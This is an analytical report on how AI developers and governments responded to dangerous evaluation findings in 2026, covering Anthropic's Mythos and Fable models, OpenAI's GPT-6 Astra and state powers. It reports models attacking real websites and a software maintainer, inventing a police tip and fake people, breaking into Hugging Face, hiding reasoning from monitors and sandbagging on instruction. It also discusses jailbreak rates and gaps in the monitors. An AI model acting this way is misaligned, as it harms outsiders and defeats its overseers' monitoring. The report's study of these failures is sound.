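Anthropic restricted the model itself only briefly but kept limits on its hacking ability for longer, loosening them over time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Glasswing grew in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. This was roughly the plan it had announced in April, when it wrote that it hoped eventually to offer such models to all its users.

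### Misbehaviour on real websites

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked live systems during hacking evaluations, which it had run without the usual safeguards. One outside testing environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK institute.

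Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and moved teams to security work, and that the teams could not return to their old jobs until they had met set conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person. METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and confidential information.

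On 9 October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had also acted improperly on real websites, including some US government sites. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) lists examples: the models exploited simple software flaws, submitted forms they should have left alone and got around data restrictions. One sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide.

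Anthropic called the impact minimal but responded firmly, suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Outside pressure may have played a part, because Prokerala reports that the incidents prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. The false tip dated from July, and Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

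### What acting on the findings cost

Anthropic has disclosed only some of the costs:

| Action | Delay | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining Opus 4 | Unknown | Several more rounds of training |
| ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 | Probably short, since work had begun early | Unknown |
| Alignment review of Mythos Preview | 24 hours before wide internal use | Staff time |
| Withholding Mythos Preview | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | Lost sales, up to $100 million in free use for partners, $4 million in donations |
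| Safeguards on Fable 5 | Unknown, but within those nine weeks | Extra staff, weaker answers in up to 5% of sessions, some customers' goodwill |
| Pauses after the summer's incidents | Brief for internal hacking tests, otherwise unknown | Teams taken off other work |
| Suspending internet access in October | None known | Less realistic tests |

The table's entry on customers' goodwill refers to a rule requiring Anthropic to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. The company has said the rule has real costs with customers but has given no figure.

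Withholding Mythos Preview was probably the most expensive of these decisions. The free use was worth at most $100 million, and the computing for it cost Anthropic less than that if the company prices its models above cost. Lost sales over nine weeks would have exceeded $100 million if a general release had brought in just over $11 million a week, which seems likely for a company with so many users.

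But Anthropic may not have had the computing power to make those sales. When it launched Fable 5, at less than half the price, it planned to take the model off its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. If the computers that would have run Mythos Preview were serving paying users of other models, the true loss was smaller.

The cases partly support the idea that developers act most readily on findings when doing so requires little of them. The 24-hour review and the October suspension caused little disruption and delayed no launch. Mythos Preview is the main exception, and it suggests that a sufficiently frightening result can justify a real sacrifice, at least for two months. Anthropic went ahead with both models after changing how it would do so. Axios similarly observed in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases and pausing some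 training, but that neither was stopping.

### A policy that changed as the models improved

Anthropic's rules required some of this caution, but the company stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the most expensive part, withholding Mythos Preview. The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models and automated research, but not hacking. Some critics concluded that the policy had failed to govern the most dangerous model Anthropic had made. Others thought this criticism unfair, because a company can have reasons for caution that its policy does not cover. Both have a point, since Anthropic behaved better than its rules required but could apparently have sold the model without breaking them.

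Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since 2023. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, its first model released under ASL-3, the company narrowed the security half of ASL-3 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log. The old wording may have promised more than anyone could deliver, because trusted employees are among the hardest thieves to stop. Critics objected that a commitment means little if the company can weaken it the week before it applies.

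Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, was a much larger change. Earlier versions required the company to decide which safety level each model needed and apply the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 still requires it to address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk, which the company sets out in regular Risk Reports. It also treats the full list of safeguards as measures for the whole industry to adopt, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt all of them alone.

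Anthropic moved away from strict thresholds partly because it risked falling behind less careful rivals, but it also had a practical reason. Mythos Preview scored so highly on most of Anthropic's clear-cut tests that they no longer showed the model's limits, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and the impressions of staff. Its threshold for automated research was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet do this, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

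Critics reply that a fixed rule is useful precisely when there is doubt. The rule that applied to Opus 4 required stronger safeguards if Anthropic could not rule out a danger. An overall judgement leaves more discretion to the people making it, who work for the company that wants to release the model. A promise to hold back also matters most when it is expensive to keep, and keeping it becomes more expensive as models get stronger.

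Not every change loosened the policy. Anthropic redrew its sabotage threshold to cover several models already in use, and the Risk Reports give outsiders more of its reasoning to criticise. In April, version 3.1 made only small changes.

Anthropic's treatment of one biological threshold is more troubling. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" skilled teams create new weapons far deadlier than a natural pandemic such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had crossed it, because they make any scientist more productive. It decided that the threshold meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, judged that Mythos Preview fell short, and said it would probably rewrite the policy to match that interpretation.

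The literal reading of the threshold would be a poor guide to danger, and Anthropic had evidence for its conclusion. In a trial, biology graduates using the model could not produce a plan without critical flaws, and neither could the model alone. The M16's managers also found a reason to move a limit in 1964, when they let Colt deliver rifles that fired faster than the specification allowed. They had no test evidence for the new limit, whereas Anthropic published its reasoning and results. But Anthropic had written the threshold, run most of the tests and then decided what the threshold meant.

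## OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating, "Critical", which it had never given a model before. It released the model to the public two days later. OpenAI does not seem to have overruled its own finding, because its rules allow it to release a "Critical" model if the safeguards are good enough, and its advisers seem to have agreed that they were. It is harder to judge how good the safeguards needed to be, because OpenAI had not said so in advance.

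### What the two ratings require

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. A "Critical" ability could introduce a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". In hacking, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a broad goal.

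Both ratings require safeguards before release, but for a Critical model OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not define that standard, and its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It applied the April 2025 definition of Critical to Astra, though it may have updated other parts of the document first.

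At both levels, the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive decides. OpenAI could have lowered its requirements if it had been able to "rigorously confirm" that a less careful competitor had released a comparable model, but it did not use that argument for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases its case for the release entirely on the model's safeguards.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

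The framework's wording had already caused a dispute at the lower level, High. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The group alleged that this also broke California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

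According to Fortune, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also carry out long tasks without direction. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The framework's wording supports the complaint. Its list of safeguards unconditionally requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in hacking. Autonomy is mentioned only in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. OpenAI's interpretation isn't absurd, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to do harm. But OpenAI could have amended the text beforehand, and instead it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour when it had a model to release. As with Anthropic's biological threshold, the company's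 interpretation of its own rule made it unnecessary to overrule the testers.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI was stricter with itself over Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Further tests confirmed that conclusion by 1 September.

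OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the results come from Irregular, an outside security laboratory:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
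| Irregular: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long simulated attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular: the hardest attacks on real systems | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model was partly remembering published flaws, so it built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

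The most direct evidence came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but gave the model no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, though on a version that lacked some protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also built a working attack on a protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

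OpenAI could have argued from these results that Astra was only High. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones. The framework's definition of Critical also requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's published laboratory trials covered one browser and one operating system.

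OpenAI had reasons besides caution to avoid that argument. Shortly before, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test, which would have made a lenient rating hard to defend. The Critical label also advertises how capable the model is. Still, OpenAI accepted an alarming interpretation of the evidence when a milder one was possible, and it lost time and computing power as a result.

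### Four weeks of preparation

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training in response to the Hugging Face incident, not the rating. Afterwards, the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and held back some smaller experimental runs for longer. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but does not say when it would otherwise have released the model.

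Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted its copies of Astra, isolated the computers that ran it and monitored everything the model did with software tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the work. New models had to pass alignment tests before wide internal use, and OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

For the public version, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and kept classifiers that block dangerous answers. It also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning as well as its actions and can stop a task. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power. The safeguards also sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work.

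Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features at first. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, everyone else could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but not for writing attacks. OpenAI planned to widen access gradually through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals.

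OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and also rated it Critical. The best-documented change before that launch concerned biology. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the non-profit research group SecureBio, describes a test that asked the model to help evade the screening of dangerous biological orders. An early variant rarely refused when the outer classifiers were switched off. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The corrected variant refused every request in the test. The full set of safeguards had blocked these requests all along, so the fault was in an inner layer of protection.

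OpenAI acted on this finding within about a week, and the outside testers could check the repair. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without such a check from Apollo. But OpenAI's repair was fairly easy and didn't threaten the launch, so this case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a more disruptive finding.

### Weak points in the monitoring

The new monitor works alongside Astra instead of approving each action in advance, and OpenAI warns that harm can therefore occur before the monitor intervenes. The monitor does not cover one of the older interfaces for programmers, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In some other uses, it cannot connect separate requests into one task or pause the task automatically.

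More worryingly, Astra can hide its reasoning better than Sol could. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

The UK AI Security Institute added to these doubts before the release. It found that Astra could follow instructions about the content of its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it did not have time to finish testing the model as an agent.

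These results weaken the case that the safeguards were sufficient, but they don't undermine the Critical rating, because a model that hides its ability can only make itself look less dangerous. OpenAI's main reply is that Astra concealed things only when instructed to and behaved better than Sol overall. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra could not hide complicated reasoning that needs many written steps.

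However, a test built around a known incident may miss other forms of the same fault. On 28 September, less than four weeks after the release, the AI Security Institute published an evaluation in which Astra carried out more unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated, but they contradict the impression that Astra was simply better behaved. OpenAI cannot have overruled this result, because it came after the company's decision, but a longer period of outside testing might have produced it in time.

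### From a test network to ordinary use

The strongest outside evidence for the Critical rating came on 1 December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. Specialists had reviewed its security, and the testers had not deliberately added a way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while Sol never did. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models.

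GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median cost was $168, which many criminals could afford.

Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, though it is unclear how much this helped. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's earlier simulations also had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. A real security team might notice an intruder within five hours, but many companies have nobody watching at night.

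The safeguards make the largest measurable difference. OpenAI asked Astra to write demonstration attacks, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with ordinary access and 92% with the access that Daybreak gives approved defenders. An ordinary user who simply asks therefore can't use most of the ability shown in the institute's test.

Attackers would try to trick the model instead of simply asking. With the outer safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. If a classifier then blocked 95% of the harmful answers, the chance would fall to about 0.4% per attempt and about 4% over ten attempts.

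The 95% figure is invented, and real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can reuse a trick that works. The calculation also assumes that tricks that fool the model don't also fool the classifier. Four outside companies tested the complete system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find some that produced help with writing attacks, and the company added protections against them.

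A test with safeguards off is a poor forecast of what ordinary users will do, but it is useful for estimating what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, or what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. It also resembles some real situations inside laboratories. OpenAI believes that its public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which implies that its agents were working without them. The AI Security Institute was running a test with the classifiers off and internet access on when a model misbehaved on the real internet.

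Testing a model without safeguards exaggerates the danger to the public, which is the safer mistake. The Army's factory tests of the M16 had the opposite bias, because Colt used the ammunition that suited its rifles. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously, advising organisations to reassess now how well they could withstand an attack.

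### Followed or overruled

If sufficient safeguards count as compliance, OpenAI followed the finding when it released Astra, because it added the safeguards its rules called for. OpenAI says an internal report on the safeguards informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and company leaders' decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The company has not published the recommendation but mentions no disagreement. The board could have reversed the decision and apparently did not.

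OpenAI's framework does not require the company to keep a model with Critical abilities off the market regardless of its safeguards, and no tester is known to have recommended that. Someone who thinks such a model should never be released would say that OpenAI ignored its own rating, but this is an objection to OpenAI's rules. The objection is reasonable if the safeguards are weaker than the company believes.

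It is less clear that OpenAI complied with the instruction to halt development. From 7 August it had a model that might be Critical, yet it continued smaller-scale work for more than three weeks before it determined whether the model was. Strictly, the halt applies only once a model has reached the threshold, and by then, OpenAI said, the necessary safeguards were in place. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 was stricter, because it required the company to treat a danger it could not rule out like one it had confirmed.

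OpenAI therefore followed the finding on release and partly followed it on development. That is better than overruling the finding, but it is a limited test of the company's restraint. OpenAI wrote the Critical standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it, and the leaders who wanted to launch the model also decided that it passed. The release came 27 days after the first public warning. Outsiders cannot tell whether that was enough time to make Astra safe or whether OpenAI chose a standard it could meet in a month.

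### Models that may never be released

Some employees doubt that safeguards can keep up with the models' capabilities. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more capable than the ones they sold, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

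OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe. Neither company denied the employees' concerns in its reply. But those concerns are not test findings, and Axios did not report that leaders had rejected a recommendation from their testers.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers but not from a model that breaks out during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework covers important models used only inside the company, but its promise to publish test results applies to "major deployments". If OpenAI kept a dangerous model for its own researchers and overruled a warning about it, the public might never find out.

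## What governments can do with evaluation results

The Army's favourable tests of the AR-15 began to matter when McNamara's office, which had authority over the Army, could demand an answer and act on it. Governments are the obvious candidates for that role with AI developers. By December 2026 several had testing bodies or rules, but they differed in what they could do about a bad result. Under a disclosure rule, the developer must reveal the result but still decides what to do about it. Under a duty to act, it must also reduce the danger. Only a power to block lets officials stop a release that the developer wants.

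### The British test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards, as it normally did. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, a model had acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

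The institute's own choices had made this more likely. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Anthropic initially said, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such models safely. In October the company published its own analysis of the model's behaviour, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which acknowledges that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

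UK AISI summarised its follow-up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published on the same day as Anthropic's assessment. Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as part of the exercise, which might have excused the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

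With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it simply continued the task, it attacked in every run the investigators observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was fictional were often poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the investigators found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They called this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task.

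### Whether later models improved

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 other simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a record of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among later Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

Anthropic may have fixed the fault, or the newer models may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspected a test in 98% of runs, its overall attack rate would fall to about 1%, even if it behaved no better when it thought nobody was checking.

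That is an extreme case, and some evidence suggests real improvement. When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that suspected a test might give the same reasons as the newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the change. The institute says it cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models were also much more aware of being tested.

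*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a different test, Anthropic's own simulations, found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The rate fell in both tests, but someone who saw only the institute's 0.3%, and not Anthropic's 30%, might think the problem was solved.

### What the institute could and could not require

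The institute could control its own laboratory. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, and later tightened limits on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It also warned GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and published its findings.

The institute had no power to make Anthropic do anything. Anthropic cooperated closely with the investigation, and a few researchers on each side could read the complete records of the runs, but the two organisations had to agree the terms. The institute addressed its recommendations to other evaluators, urging them to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. It is not known to have advised Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, so Anthropic did not overrule it.

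The institute could not even insist on testing the next model. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government. The news came about five weeks after the incident report, but there is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but this does not seem to explain the refusal, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 despite similar limits.

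The institute was able to include Mythos 5.1 in its study by October, but the model was already in use by then. Testing a model before release can change the safeguards it is released with, as the institute's earlier tests did, according to Ticong. The institute's influence therefore depends on developers continuing to invite it to run such tests. This gives it a reason to be tactful, although its reports on Mythos 5 were fairly blunt.

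### The American order of June 2026

The clearest case of a government restricting a frontier model after a test finding came a month before the British incident. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models.

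The finding came from Amazon, whose researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the weakness. The government may have known more than it told Anthropic, but a company can't correct a finding or show that it has fixed the problem if it doesn't know what the finding is.

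The government's own testers may have taken a milder view. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce had restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. However, this is Anthropic's account, and it doesn't say whether CAISI had formed that opinion before 12 June. Outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce overruled its testers, acted before asking them or was worried about something else.

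The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with working to address the risks. The remaining restrictions ended four days later, on terms reported by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

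It is unclear whether Commerce had the legal power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on laws about exporting sensitive technology. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

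### Requests that are hard to refuse

Two weeks after the order, the government restricted another model without using formal power. Before launch, OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and at their request it first released the model to a small group of partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

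No published result explains the request, so it is unclear whether officials were responding to a test or only to OpenAI's description of the model. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to switch off two models, and a company in that position would probably treat a request much like an order.

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that was supposed to make such reviews orderly. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. Under the June order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI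 Models* notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

In practice, advice soon became hard to distinguish from approval. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration did not give approvals for private companies' releases. Both statements could be true if officials objected to some customers and companies then dropped those customers.

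Much of what governments do with evaluation results happens in private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writes that the Commerce Department's testers were told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

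Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. But if the instruction to stop publishing is still in force, CAISI can no longer use the British institute's main means of influence, which is to publish a finding and let others ask the developer about it.

No government is publicly known to have restricted Mythos 5 because of the British findings. The Commerce Department had kept the option of reimposing its restrictions, and the conduct in July was arguably more alarming than the weakness Amazon had found. Officials may have thought a restriction unnecessary because Anthropic was already limiting access to the model and the misconduct happened with the model's safeguards off, or they may never have considered one. Without a record of any decision, the lack of a restriction cannot count as a refusal to act on a finding.

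### Powers in December 2026

American officials used voluntary arrangements and contested powers, while the states and the European Union passed laws specifically for AI. The table compares their formal powers and duties.

| Body or rule | Must the developer disclose a bad result? | Must it act on the result? | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No, but the institute can publish its own findings | No | No |
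| CAISI | No | No | No, though Commerce has used export controls |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No public duty known | Only as far as it has volunteered | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in a summary at release | Only as its own safety framework promises | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Mainly as its own framework promises | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Similar to California | No |
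| EU AI Act | To regulators, but not necessarily to the public | Yes, if the model poses a "systemic risk" | Yes, within the EU |

The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. An auditor could also find that a company followed all its procedures and still released a dangerous model.

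The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer in California must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The state can also fine it for breaking its own safety framework. These rules resemble McNamara's most useful question to the Army, because the developer has to say in advance what it will do about an unwelcome result. But the developer also chooses what to commit to. OpenAI, for example, wrote the standard that a model with a "Critical" rating had to meet, so a law that held the company to its framework would have left most of the decision with its leaders.

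A bad test result is also different from an incident. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition mostly covers deaths and injuries, stolen models, and models that deceive their own developer in dangerous ways. Mythos 5's conduct in July probably would not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer. The state might never have learned of it through this law.

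According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York's law applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law to require yearly independent audits of such companies. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, a $1 million fine is much less than the cost of delaying a major model by even a week. Embarrassment and later lawsuits probably matter more than the fine.

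The EU has the strongest formal powers in the table. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can ask the developer to add safeguards, limit the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

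These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and they have two limits. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so a developer can launch a model while officials are deciding whether to object. Keeping a model off the European market also doesn't stop an American company from training it or using it at home. The July incident happened inside a test laboratory, so a ban on sales would have made no difference.

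### Proposals for a power to block

The main proposals in the US Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

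Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the regulator agreed to its release, so hesitation by officials would delay the model. Under the EU's rules, a model stays on sale until the Commission objects. The FDA, like the regulator in Schiff's bill, must approve new drugs before they can be sold, and when it departed from its advisers' recommendations, it most often kept the status quo. An AI regulator that behaved similarly would delay some safe models as well as dangerous ones.

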